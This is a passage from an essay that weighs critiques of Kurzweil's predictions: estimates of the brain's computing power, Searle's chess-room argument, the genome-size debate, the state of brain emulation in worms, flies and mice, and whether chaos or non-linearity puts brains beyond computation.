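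There are already hints that the minimum is lower for some tasks. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier, EfficientNet-B2, that needs about 10⁹ operations per picture. At ten pictures a second, roughly as many as a person can recognise, it needs 10¹⁰ operations per second. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so scaling up would give only 10¹¹ to 10¹² for the whole brain. That is almost certainly too low, since the visual cortex does much more than name objects, and such classifiers fail on altered images that wouldn't fool a person. But the example shows why a machine might match people at one task long before it matched the brain's total, and still be unable to do other tasks after passing that total.

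A brain estimate is therefore most useful for judging whether hardware is likely to be limiting AI. If 10¹⁵ is about right, any large company has for years had enough computing power to run a human-level mind, and the remaining task is to find and train the right program. If Dettmers is right, and machines can't do the same work with fewer operations than neurons use, even the largest data centres have only recently come close to having enough computing power.

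### Searle's chess room

In a 1999 review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books, Searle, who devised the Chinese room argument, granted everything Kurzweil said about the growth of computing power but argued that it was irrelevant to consciousness. His objection therefore doesn't depend on how many operations the brain performs.

Searle adapted his earlier argument to Deep Blue. This time the man in the room follows a rule book for symbols without knowing that they stand for chess positions and moves, and the rules are so good that he wins. People outside think he understands chess, but he doesn't know that he is playing it. Searle argued that Deep Blue does nothing the man doesn't do, so if following the program doesn't give the man an understanding of chess, it can't give the computer one either.

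Searle thought Kurzweil had confused simulating a process with producing it. A perfect simulation of a stomach won't digest a pizza, and by the same reasoning a perfect simulation of a brain needn't be conscious. Using neural networks makes no difference, in his view, because an ordinary symbol-processing computer can carry out any calculation a neural network can.

*Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reproduces a chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book in which he gave much the same answer that Sandberg had given about the poodles. Kurzweil says he understands English but none of his neurons does, because his understanding lies in the pattern of connections among them. Likewise, if the room understands chess, the understanding belongs to the man, the rules and the symbols together.

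This is a good answer to the claim that the room can't understand Chinese if the man in it doesn't, but it doesn't show that the room does understand. Searle's main claim is that brains cause consciousness through particular biological processes, as stomachs cause digestion through chemistry. That claim is compatible with single neurons not understanding English.

Kurzweil also argued that because devices such as cochlear implants already replace some functions of the nervous system, engineers might one day replace a whole brain bit by bit without the person losing consciousness. Searle replied that he had no objection in principle to artificial hardware with the same causal powers as neurons, but that anyone who relies on such hardware has given up the claim that only the computation matters. He also admitted that he couldn't prove a computer isn't conscious, just as he couldn't prove that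 his chair isn't.

Searle argued that computation exists only relative to someone who interprets a machine's states, since the circuit itself contains only changing voltages. The same would be true of a brain if it contains only chemicals and spikes. This helps explain why estimates of the brain's operations differ so much, because researchers have to choose which physical events to count. But the choice isn't arbitrary for every purpose, since a model that leaves out the wrong events will fail to predict what a brain does, and researchers can check its predictions.

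Searle's argument has little bearing on what machines will be able to do, and even if he is right, it wouldn't delay human-level AI. The man in the chess room wins his games, and a room whose rule book covered medicine or physics would produce correct diagnoses and useful theories. If Searle is right, a machine might outperform people at everything without experiencing anything. That would matter a great deal to anyone planning to copy their mind into a computer, as Kurzweil hopes people will.

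Speed doesn't help settle the dispute either. If the man looked up his symbols a million times faster, Searle would say that he still understood nothing. In Kurzweil's view, understanding depends on the pattern, so a slow room with the right rules would also understand chess, although it might take centuries to make a single move.

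## Whether hardware growth brings the software of the brain

Kurzweil expected to get the software for a brain-scale computer by reverse-engineering the brain, or working out how it functions by examining its parts. If he was right, faster hardware would also lead to the software, because neuroscientists' scanners and simulations improve along with computers.

### Kurzweil's plan

In Kurzweil's 2005 plan, scientists scan the brain in ever finer detail, build a computer model of each of its several hundred regions, and check the models against experiments. Once they understand how a region works, engineers can improve on its method and run it on electronics. Kurzweil thought the ability to scan and model the brain was already growing exponentially, and that the models lagged only slightly behind the scans. One of his main examples was Watts's model of hearing, which draws on studies of particular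 types of neuron and can locate and identify sounds in real time.

Kurzweil didn't expect engineers to copy every connection in the brain. He argued that a brain region is simpler to describe than a single neuron, just as a few formulas can describe a circuit that multiplies two numbers, although the physics of each transistor in it is complicated. The comparison is weaker than it seems because engineers build chips in layers so that programmers never have to think about transistors, while evolution didn't select brains for being easy to describe.

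### How much design fits in a genome

Kurzweil pointed to the size of the human genome to show that the task was manageable. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetitive, and he estimated it would compress to 30 to 100 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. About half of that describes the brain. Recording the full state of an adult brain would take around 10¹⁸ bits. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil therefore concluded that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. Repetition, randomness and learning account for the difference. For example, the genome contains the basic wiring pattern of the cerebellum only once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times.

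In 2010, press reports quoted a version of this argument that put the brain's share at 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". In his view, the genome is a set of molecular tools, and the brain results from billions of cells affecting one another and responding to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a short brain protein that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's count. Biologists couldn't work out what it does from its sequence and had to do experiments on how it interacts with other proteins.

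Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive a brain from the genome, and had only wanted to rebut people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) pointed out that both men agree that reverse-engineering the brain requires examining it. They disagreed about whether the genome's size limits the complexity of the brain's design. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers said it doesn't, because development keeps adding information. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on it.

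They are partly talking about different quantities. A short program can print a billion digits of π. The digits look patternless, but they contain no more information than the program does, because anyone who has the program can produce them again. Cells that interact by fixed rules are similar, since they can make the result more complicated without adding information. Chance and experience do add information. Roughly,

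information in an adult brain ≤ genome + rest of the egg cell + experience + chance.

Kurzweil's limit applies to the first term, and he argued that the second wouldn't change the total much. Myers's games and operating systems correspond to the third. So Kurzweil is right that the inherited design is compact, but it isn't a finished mind, as Myers argues.

Evidence from a millimetre-long worm, *C. elegans*, supports both of them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that up to 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and that some differ even between genetically identical worms. The genome therefore doesn't fully determine the wiring of even a 300-neuron nervous system. But these worms all crawl, feed and find food, which suggests that a working brain doesn't need one exact wiring diagram.

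The size of a design is also a poor guide to how long it will take to find. A protein's sequence is short, but biologists spent half a century trying to predict its folded shape from it, until DeepMind largely succeeded in 2020 with AlphaFold, a neural network trained on known structures. Myers predicted in 2010 that by 2020 nobody would be able to derive a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence, and he was right. His best objection was that Kurzweil had no measure of how much we know about the brain, how much we need to know, or how fast we are learning it. Without those measures, Kurzweil can't predict when we will find the brain's design, even if his limit on its size is correct.

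### Does understanding grow exponentially?

The best-known attack on Kurzweil's timetable is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves. They described a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding a natural system makes the next one harder because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their view that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Allen and Greaves added that breakthroughs come irregularly, which makes an exponential forecast unreliable.

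AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into three possible sources of software: scientists could come to understand the brain in detail, they could duplicate a brain, or programmers could build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objects that they offered no measure of progress, so we can't conclude that researchers will miss a particular date, even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go. Myers found the same fault in Kurzweil. Harder problems also don't have to stop progress. As with chip design, it matters whether researchers' tools improve faster than their problems get harder.

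The neuroscientist David Linden accepted much more of Kurzweil's case. In *The Singularity is Far*, he agreed that the mind resides in the brain, that the tools for studying it are improving exponentially, and that science will eventually explain how it works. But he thought Kurzweil had confused collecting data with understanding them. For example, the cost of reading genomes had fallen exponentially, but nobody looked at the human sequence and suddenly understood how an egg becomes a baby. Researchers had also mapped where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, and they found the map very useful, but it had led to few sudden insights. Linden thought understanding was growing only linearly, mostly through slow work in small laboratories.

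Linden was also sceptical of nanobots, microscopic robots that Kurzweil expected to enter the brain through its blood vessels in the late 2020s and scan it from inside. Each would be seven thousandths of a millimetre wide, about half the width of a typical neuron's cell body. Linden compared moving one through brain tissue to driving a Volkswagen through a car park full of SUVs parked half an inch apart, with vital cables filling the gaps. As of late 2026, nobody is close to building such a device. Researchers instead map the brain's wiring by cutting dead brains into very thin slices and photographing them.

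Figures from Zanichelli and colleagues give a rough measure of how fast neuroscience data are growing. The amount of neural activity that researchers can record at once, measured by the number of neurons and the sampling rate, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, halving about every five years. Both trends may well be exponential, but they are slower than the trend in computing. Understanding has no unit of measurement, so nobody can show that it grows linearly. Still, Zanichelli and colleagues report that neuroscientists don't yet know which biological details an accurate model of a brain needs, which is much closer to what Linden expected than to what Kurzweil did.

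### The pattern-recognition theory

In his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil described what he believed was the basic algorithm of the neocortex, the part of the cortex that does most of our perceiving and reasoning. It was a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. When someone reads the word "apple", the lowest recognisers detect lines and curves, those above them combine these into letters, and still higher ones combine the letters into the word.

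The psychologist Gary Marcus (2012), in *Ray Kurzweil’s Dubious New Theory of Mind*, wrote that Kurzweil's idea of hierarchical pattern recognition had been around since the late 1950s and closely resembled a well-known computer model of vision from 1980. He objected that Kurzweil hadn't built a program based on the theory and compared its behaviour with people's. He also argued that the theory explained too little, because rodents presumably recognise patterns in a hierarchy too, but they don't talk. Marcus concluded that Kurzweil had reverse-engineered his own companies' software and presented the result as a theory of the mind. Ari Schulman, in a review quoted by The New Atlantis, likewise traced the theory to Kurzweil's old text-recognition systems.

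Kurzweil argued that AI systems wouldn't work as well as they do unless they were mathematically equivalent to the biology they imitate. But Deep Blue and Kasparov often chose equally good moves by very different methods. A letter in The New York Review of Books called this kind of mistake "confusing analogues with homologues", which means treating two things that do the same job as if they shared a structure and origin.

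Marcus also argued that pattern recognisers didn't work well enough in practice. Google had just trained a large one on ten million YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores, and it had learned to recognise cats. But it got 15.8 percent right when sorting pictures into 20,000 categories. Marcus called this dismal, though guessing would have scored 0.005 percent. Later that month, Marcus (2012) wrote in *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* that such networks were far from being able to use abstract knowledge, such as what objects are for, and that the most powerful AI systems combined them with techniques like deductive reasoning.

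This was a fair description of AI in 2012, but it was a poor guide to what networks could learn. Language models acquired a lot of abstract knowledge just from predicting text. But their success doesn't support Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex, because a transformer can work well whether or not the brain does anything similar.

### An intelligence of its own kind

In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, the biologist Thomas Ray says he thinks copying the brain is the wrong goal. He compares it to early cinema, when people filmed stage plays because they didn't yet know what else film could do. He also imagines robots with silicon brains who have never heard of carbon-based life. One of them brings in a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water, and asks whether they could build a computer from it. The robots might think of tiny molecular switches, but never of neurons. Ray thinks we are just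 as badly placed to guess what form intelligence would naturally take in a digital computer.

He also made the practical objection that the brain works partly through chemicals that spread between its cells, and that a metal copy would behave differently because it would have different physical properties. This is a good argument against expecting artificial neurons to work like real ones. It is weaker against a program that calculates the effects of those chemicals, although someone would first have to measure them.

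Ray accepted that computers would probably match the brain's raw power one day, but doubted that anyone could organise that power into intelligence. The largest programs already had tens of millions of lines and were hard to manage, and software complexity didn't grow with Moore's law. He suggested letting programs evolve freely in "wildlife reserves" on idle computers, though he admitted that the programs evolved so far contained at most a few thousand bits of genetic information.

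Thomas Ray was right that machine intelligence wouldn't need to copy the brain, but he overlooked training as a way around the limits of programming. Nobody writes a language model's billions of parameters by hand, so their number isn't limited by how much code people can manage. Ray also predicted an alien intelligence, but language models seem more human than he expected because they learn from human writing and pick up much of how people talk and reason, even though they work very differently inside.

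### Copying a brain without understanding it

Brain emulation might avoid the need for a theory of thought. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied to Allen that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Chalmers gave the idea its standard philosophical form in his 2010 paper on the singularity:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine before long.
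3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

He called the brain a "machine" only in the sense that its behaviour results from its parts interacting according to physical laws, and his "before long" could mean within centuries. If each part of the model affects the others as the corresponding part of the brain did, the model should behave like the brain, even if nobody can explain how it thinks. Running the model on faster hardware would then produce a speed superintelligence.

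The second premise is the hardest to establish. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis denies that any digital computer could reproduce a brain. Even if one could, its builders would need to know how each kind of brain part behaves, as Allen and Greaves argued, and which parts they can leave out. Ray noticed that Kurzweil wavered on this point. In one passage Kurzweil wrote that we need only copy the brain literally, then added that doing it properly requires knowing which of its mechanisms process information.

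Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which may produce the right outputs for different reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't.

### Worm, fly and mouse

The table summarises the state of the field as Zanichelli and colleagues described it in late 2025.

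| | Worm | Fruit fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring mapped | Whole nervous system, several times | Whole brain and nerve cord | 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Neurons recorded at once | About half | Much of the brain, but often without separating single cells | About a million, or 1 percent |
| Leading model | 136 neurons in a simulated body | Over 127,000 neurons, no body | Parts of the cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
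| Behaviour reproduced | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical | Neural responses behind feeding and grooming | None from a whole-brain model |
| Speed | Body and surroundings run in real time | One graphics processor can run an insect-sized model | Real time is difficult |

The worm *C. elegans* is the best test of whether a wiring diagram is enough. Scientists have had its wiring diagram for decades, as Marcus (2012), in *The Brain In The Machine*, and other sceptics point out. But when researchers activated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs, the results often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some signals travel outside the synapses. The most complete model of the worm, BAAIWorm, has detailed neurons, 96 muscles and simulated water to swim in. Its makers could check only five of its neurons against direct electrical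 recordings, and they estimated the properties of the others from similar cells.

Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict their brain activity. The predictions were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The group estimated from scaling that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. An ordinary home computer can run a worm model, so a faster machine wouldn't solve the problem.

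The most encouraging result for Cannon's side comes from the fly. Shiu and colleagues built a model from the fly's wiring, with very simple neurons. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that stimulating the model's sugar sensors made a feeding neuron fire at about 80 percent of its maximum. The model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, including which neurons the fly needs for feeding. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report. So wiring alone can explain a surprising amount, at least in well-studied circuits. But the model's neurons don't fire until stimulated, and it leaves out most of the slower chemical signals that change a fly's state.

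Other researchers have built simulated flies that walk and fly convincingly. An artificial neural network controls one of the best. The network learned by reinforcement and by imitating the recorded movements of real flies, without a map of a fly's brain.

For the mouse, hardware does become a constraint, mainly because of memory. A model with simple neurons would need about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single leading AI chip can already provide. But it would also need one to two trillion bytes of memory, and such a chip has at most 288 billion. Just holding the model would take four to seven chips, which would also have to exchange signals fast enough. A company could easily afford that many chips, but nobody knows how to connect the model's neurons. Mapping a whole mouse brain in enough detail would produce about a billion billion bytes of images, and researchers have so far mapped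 one cubic millimetre.

Hardware can advance well beyond what biologists know about the brain. In 2012, IBM's Compass project simulated half a trillion neurons, more than five times as many as a human brain has, on 96 of the world's fastest computers, but nobody knew how to connect the neurons so that they would think. A lack of biological data is still the main constraint on brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so progress might be faster with more people.

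### AI without a decoded brain

Capable AI came from the third source on AI Impacts' list, building something from scratch. The language models that can now answer PhD-level science questions are trained networks, and their developers didn't need a theory of the neocortex. Neuroscience did supply the original idea for artificial neural networks, which Kurzweil traces to a simplified model of the neuron from 1943, but that was long before the exponential growth in brain data he was counting on. More recently, much of the help has gone the other way, with AI tracing neurons for neuroscientists. The human work needed for each fruit fly neuron fell from 11.2 hours in a 2018 project to 19 minutes in one from 2021.

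Allen and Greaves were therefore right that a deep understanding of the brain would come slowly, but wrong that nobody could create the software without it. They assumed that people have to understand intelligence before they can build it, but developers built language models without that understanding. Ray doubted that people could ever write such complex software, and his argument failed for much the same reason. Linden has done better because he made no forecast about AI and doubted only that nanobots and mind-uploading would arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, which still looks right.

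Kurzweil's date of 2029 for the software looks good, but reverse-engineering the brain, which he considered the most promising way to get it, proved unnecessary. Hardware growth helped mainly by making it affordable to train large networks. The same chapter of his 2005 book describes something much closer to what happened than his plans for scanning the brain were. One of his companies had spent years training a computer to recognise speech by playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its mistakes, after which anyone could download the result in seconds. He told the story to show how easily machines can share what they learn.

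## Non-linear brain dynamics and whether a computer can reproduce them

Allen and Linden thought understanding the brain would take much longer than Kurzweil expected. Some critics go further and argue that no computer could ever reproduce a brain, no matter how fast it was or how much biologists knew. Their usual reason is that the brain is non-linear, meaning the effects its cells have on one another don't simply add up.

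### Linear and non-linear systems

A system is linear if its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each. A spring scale is roughly linear. If one apple stretches the spring by 1 centimetre and another stretches it by 2, both together stretch it by 3.

A neuron's response to two signals, by contrast, can differ from the sum of its responses to each. Suppose its voltage rests 15 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) below the threshold for firing, and each signal raises it by 10. Neither signal alone produces a spike, but together they produce one. Nobody can therefore work out what a network of neurons will do by testing each input separately and adding the results.

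Some non-linear systems are also chaotic. They follow fixed rules with no randomness, but tiny differences in where they start grow exponentially. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives an example with a one-line rule, which is to square a number, subtract 1.9 and repeat:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ² − 1.9.

Starting from 0.5, the next values are −1.65, 0.8225 and about −1.22. The values keep jumping between −2 and 2 without settling into a repeating pattern. Starting from 0.5000000001 gives almost the same values for about 44 steps, after which the two sequences no longer resemble each other.

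Chaos occurs only in non-linear systems, but many of them aren't chaotic. For example, a slightly stronger signal usually makes no difference to the single neuron above.

### One extra spike

Whether a whole brain is chaotic depends on what happens to small disturbances. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) studied the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. They estimated from recordings in living rats that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be nearly 800 extra spikes in the next round and about 22,000 in the one after. Neurons that inhibit others keep the total from growing this fast, but the extra spike soon changes which neurons fire and when.

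London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to anything the animal senses. With this much noise, a brain that relied on the exact timing of every spike would be very unreliable. They concluded that the cortex probably works mainly with firing rates, or how many spikes neurons produce over a period. It could also use large, sudden jumps in voltage, which would stand out from the noise, but these were very rare in their recordings.

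Timing does seem to matter in some circuits. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from neurons in mice feeling objects with their whiskers (*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*). The neurons' responses varied less from touch to touch than they would if spikes came at random around an average rate. Often they varied as little as is mathematically possible, given that spikes come in whole numbers.

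A computer model suggests how both results could be true. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, simulated 31,346 rat neurons with 36 million synapses. They saved the model's state, then ran it twice with different random events in the cells. Within 20 milliseconds, the two runs differed more than half as much as unrelated runs do. When they kept the random events the same and added a single spike, the runs still diverged, so the model is chaotic. But when the model received signals like those from a moving whisker, a small group of neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments in every run. Outside signals can therefore override the chaos for a while, at least in some cells.

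### Four critics with different arguments

Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel make the strongest claim, arguing in their 2015 book *The Relativistic Brain* that no Turing machine can simulate a brain. Nicolelis repeats it in *The human brain, the true creator of everything, cannot be simulated* (2018). Their argument about non-linearity is roughly as follows.

1. The brain's most important features come from non-linear interactions among billions of cells.
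2. Nobody can predict the results of such interactions in detail, just as nobody can predict the weather or the stock market in detail.
3. If nobody can predict something, no algorithm describes it.
4. Computers can only follow algorithms, so no computer can reproduce a brain.

Three other critics make similar but distinct claims. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, stresses that people are complex and chaotic, but he doesn't argue that this makes brains non-computable. Arkady Plotnitsky, a philosopher and cultural theorist, doubts that anyone can simulate microscopic physics closely enough. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denies that the brain is computational, mainly because of its chemistry.

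Nicolelis and Cicurel are right that the brain is non-linear and that nobody can predict its activity in detail. Their conclusion about what computers can do does not follow from this.

### Computing without a formula

In an interview with Kathleen Miles, Nicolelis described non-computable functions as "things that cannot be solved analytically". This confuses two very different things. Solving an equation analytically means finding a formula that gives the answer directly, and for most non-linear equations nobody has one. A computer can manage without a formula by taking many small steps. If a quantity x changes at the rate f(x), then after a short time h

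x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h f(x(t)),

and the computer repeats the calculation from the new value. For well-behaved equations, smaller steps give a more accurate answer. Astronomers use methods like this to follow three or more bodies attracting one another, for which there is no simple general formula. A function is non-computable only if no algorithm gives the right value for every input, however long it runs. The halting problem is an example.

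Artificial neural networks depend on non-linear units. A typical unit adds up its inputs and, if the total is negative, outputs zero. Without steps like this, extra layers would be useless. If one layer triples its input and the next doubles the result, the two together multiply by six, which a single layer could do. A computer running a language model therefore calculates the behaviour of a very large non-linear system every time it produces a word.

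### Unpredictable but computable

The squaring rule shows why an unpredictable process can still be computable. A programmer can write the rule in one line, and a computer starting from exactly 0.5 can calculate the hundredth value to any desired accuracy by carrying about 25 extra digits. Prediction fails only when the starting value comes from measuring a real object, because no measurement is perfect. The algorithm still works, but we lack information about the object. The halting problem differs because no algorithm exists for it, even when we have all the information.

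Nicolelis pointed out that nobody can predict, second by second, what he will search for online, but a useful simulation of a brain doesn't need to. A climate model can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in 2060, but it can reproduce the seasons and roughly how often it rains. An emulation of a person would also soon start making small choices that the original didn't make. But judging by London and colleagues' result, the original might have made different choices too if one neuron had fired one extra time. An emulation that kept the person's memories, skills and character would have what matters for intelligence.

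People are also more predictable than the argument implies. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour in humans at every scale, from molecules to societies, and calls the claim that people are wholly unpredictable "clearly false". For example, we can be fairly sure which language a friend will speak next year.

A network can behave reliably even if its individual spikes vary. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model with many more neurons than features to represent, so many different spike patterns can represent the same features. The model's spikes varied a lot, but what they represented stayed stable.

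Nicolelis also argued from evolution. He said that we wouldn't be here if the history of life were rerun, and that nobody can reverse-engineer a thing that nobody built. But an object can be easy to copy even if its history is impossible to repeat. For example, anyone can copy the unpredictable order of a well-shuffled pack of cards by looking at them. Brains are vastly harder to read than cards. This is a serious practical problem, but it has nothing to do with how brains evolved.

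### Plotnitsky and microscopic physics

In *Introduction*, which opens a journal's collection of responses to Chalmers's paper on the singularity, Awret (2012) summarises Plotnitsky's view that nobody can simulate microphysical processes "arbitrarily closely". This is a better objection, because every simulation leaves something out. In quantum physics, for example, a program can calculate how likely each outcome is but not which one will happen.

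But a brain simulation probably doesn't need that much accuracy. Nolte and colleagues cite measurements in slices of rat brain in which a spike arriving at one kind of synapse triggered the release of chemicals only about half the time, and they give an estimate of about a tenth of the time for a living brain. If synapses fail this often, thinking is unlikely to depend on the exact position of every molecule. If a simulation's errors resembled the brain's own noise and were no larger, the simulation would differ from the brain about as much as the brain differs from itself on another occasion. Plotnitsky could still be right if thinking depended on some microscopic process whose effects don't average out, but someone would have to show that such a process exists.

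Chalmers took the objection to be about complexity and replied with a timetable. He expected researchers to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for any remaining detail inside neurons and one more for the body and its surroundings, and called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". The timetable is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks emulation is impossible, but it doesn't support Kurzweil's earlier dates.

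### Greenfield and dopamine

Greenfield (1997), in *The Brain as a Computer*, accepts that some parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum, work like a computer. But she doubts that anyone could reproduce in silicon everything done by the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Parkinson's disease comes mainly from a lack of one of these chemicals, dopamine, in a particular group of neurons. Schizophrenia is associated with too much dopamine activity elsewhere in the brain. Drugs that treat either disease can therefore cause symptoms of the other. Some other chemicals excite or inhibit neurons in similar ways but play no part in these diseases. Dopamine can also change how a neuron responds to other signals, for seconds or even hours, without having any effect of its own.

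A program could keep a separate number for each chemical in each region, and a rule for each type of receptor that responds to it. With 100 chemicals, 500 regions and 10 types of receptor per chemical, that would take 500,000 rules, which is few for a modern computer. The difficult part would be finding the rules, as it is for brain emulation in general.

Greenfield's main concern, though, was consciousness, and her argument about it is closer to Searle's. She thinks consciousness may emerge from the brain's chemistry in a way that no other material could realistically reproduce, so a computer that modeled dopamine perfectly still might not be conscious.

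Whether the brain is a computer is a separate question from whether a computer can simulate it. Marcus (2015), in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, admits that science has a poor record of comparing the brain to the latest technology. Descartes compared it to a hydraulic pump and Freud to a steam engine. The computer may be one more comparison of this kind, but that wouldn't rule out simulating the brain, since engineers use computers to simulate steam engines, which are not computers.

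### Lanier and Kurzweil on chaos

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) objected to Kurzweil's habit of drawing human history as a smooth exponential curve, writing, "If there was ever a complex, chaotic phenomenon, we are it." This remark, his best-known on the subject, is easy to take out of context because he wasn't discussing how neurons behave.

Replying in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil did apply the remark to brains. He agreed that people are chaotic but didn't see this as an obstacle. He wrote that chaos drives pattern recognition and that machines can use it just as brains do. By "chaotic methods" he meant starting from randomness and letting the system organise itself, which is looser than the mathematical meaning. A neural network that starts with random parameters and learns from examples fits his description, even if it isn't mathematically chaotic. But his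 claim that machines can use chaos is right in either sense, because a computer can follow a chaotic rule as easily as any other. Nolte and colleagues' model, for example, is chaotic and runs on an ordinary supercomputer.

Lanier has a stronger argument about speed, which is that software doesn't improve just because hardware does. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he recalls a laptop from ten years earlier that took about an hour to index its files. His new laptop was far faster but took all night, because it had many more files, indexing work often grows faster than the number of files, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of disk connections.

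Kurzweil answered with the example of speech recognition in a fuller text of his reply, *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words, while by 2001 a much more accurate program with 100,000 words cost $50. But he also estimated that the productivity of software development doubled only every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every year. Over twelve years, programmers would become four times as productive, and the same computing power would become about 4,000 times cheaper. These figures support Lanier's view that software and hardware don't improve together.

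### What a proof of non-computability would need

To show that a brain is non-computable, Nicolelis and Cicurel would have to identify a brain process whose results no algorithm can approximate to within the brain's own noise, and show that thinking depends on it. Observing brains wouldn't be enough, because any finite set of measurements of limited accuracy could have come from some program, even if only one that stores them all. A proof would therefore need a well-tested physical theory that implies the process is non-computable.

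*Turing is among us* notes that nobody has yet invented a mechanical process of computation that a Turing machine couldn't in theory approximate to any accuracy, provided the machine also receives the process's external inputs. Nicolelis and Cicurel therefore have to supply the exception, although this doesn't prove anything about brains. Danaylov (2015) reports in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* that they offer 23 predictions that could disprove their theory of the brain. This is to their credit, but even if all 23 came true, a program might still be able to produce the same brain activity.

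One possible exception is that voltages vary continuously, while a digital computer stores a limited number of digits. A perfectly precise voltage could hold unlimited information. But if a neuron works within a range of 15 millivolts and the noise is at least 2.2 millivolts, it can distinguish only about seven levels at any moment, because the noise hides smaller differences.

Even a proof that human minds can do more than any Turing machine wouldn't rule out machine intelligence. Chalmers made this point to Bringsjord, who believes that minds do have this ability. If brains use a non-computable natural process, engineers might be able to build a device that uses it too. The proof would threaten only the plan to reproduce a mind on ordinary computers.

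Nicolelis also drew conclusions about what computers would be able to do, and some have already proved wrong. He told Miles that computer-written text would have no metaphors or irony, but language models now use both routinely.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

Chaos does limit how much an intelligent machine could know about the future. Suppose a forecast starts with a small error δ, which grows as δ exp(λt), where λ measures how quickly errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ. This happens at the time T for which

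δ exp(λT) = Δ.

Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides δ by 1,000. That adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to T, however good the measurement already was.

In the example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round disk, so λ is about ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce. The table shows how far ahead someone could predict the ball's path if the disks were 2.5 centimetres wide.

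| Initial uncertainty in position | Bounces until it is as wide as a disk |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3.4 |
| A thousand times smaller | 7.7 |
| A million times smaller, about the size of an atom | 12.0 |

Each thousand-fold gain in precision adds just over four bounces. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes that this kind of limit applies to any intelligence, because quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.

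*Limits of the Technological Singularity* reports similar results. With the squaring rule, a million times more precision extended the forecast from 49 steps to 74. The paper also cites weather research that concluded local forecasts can't reach beyond 15 or 16 days, however much data forecasters collect. The formula above would allow longer forecasts with enough precision, but small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, so each gain in precision adds less time than the one before.

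A faster computer helps even less than a better measurement, because it adds no information about today's weather. It can only reduce the errors that come from dividing the atmosphere into blocks that are too large. Halving the blocks in all three dimensions, and halving the time between steps, takes 16 times as many calculations. With a computer a million times faster, forecasters could make the blocks only about 32 times smaller in each dimension. If the errors shrank in proportion, T would increase by ln(32)/λ, or about 3.5/λ, which is half the gain from measuring a thousand times more precisely.

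### Skill without long forecasts

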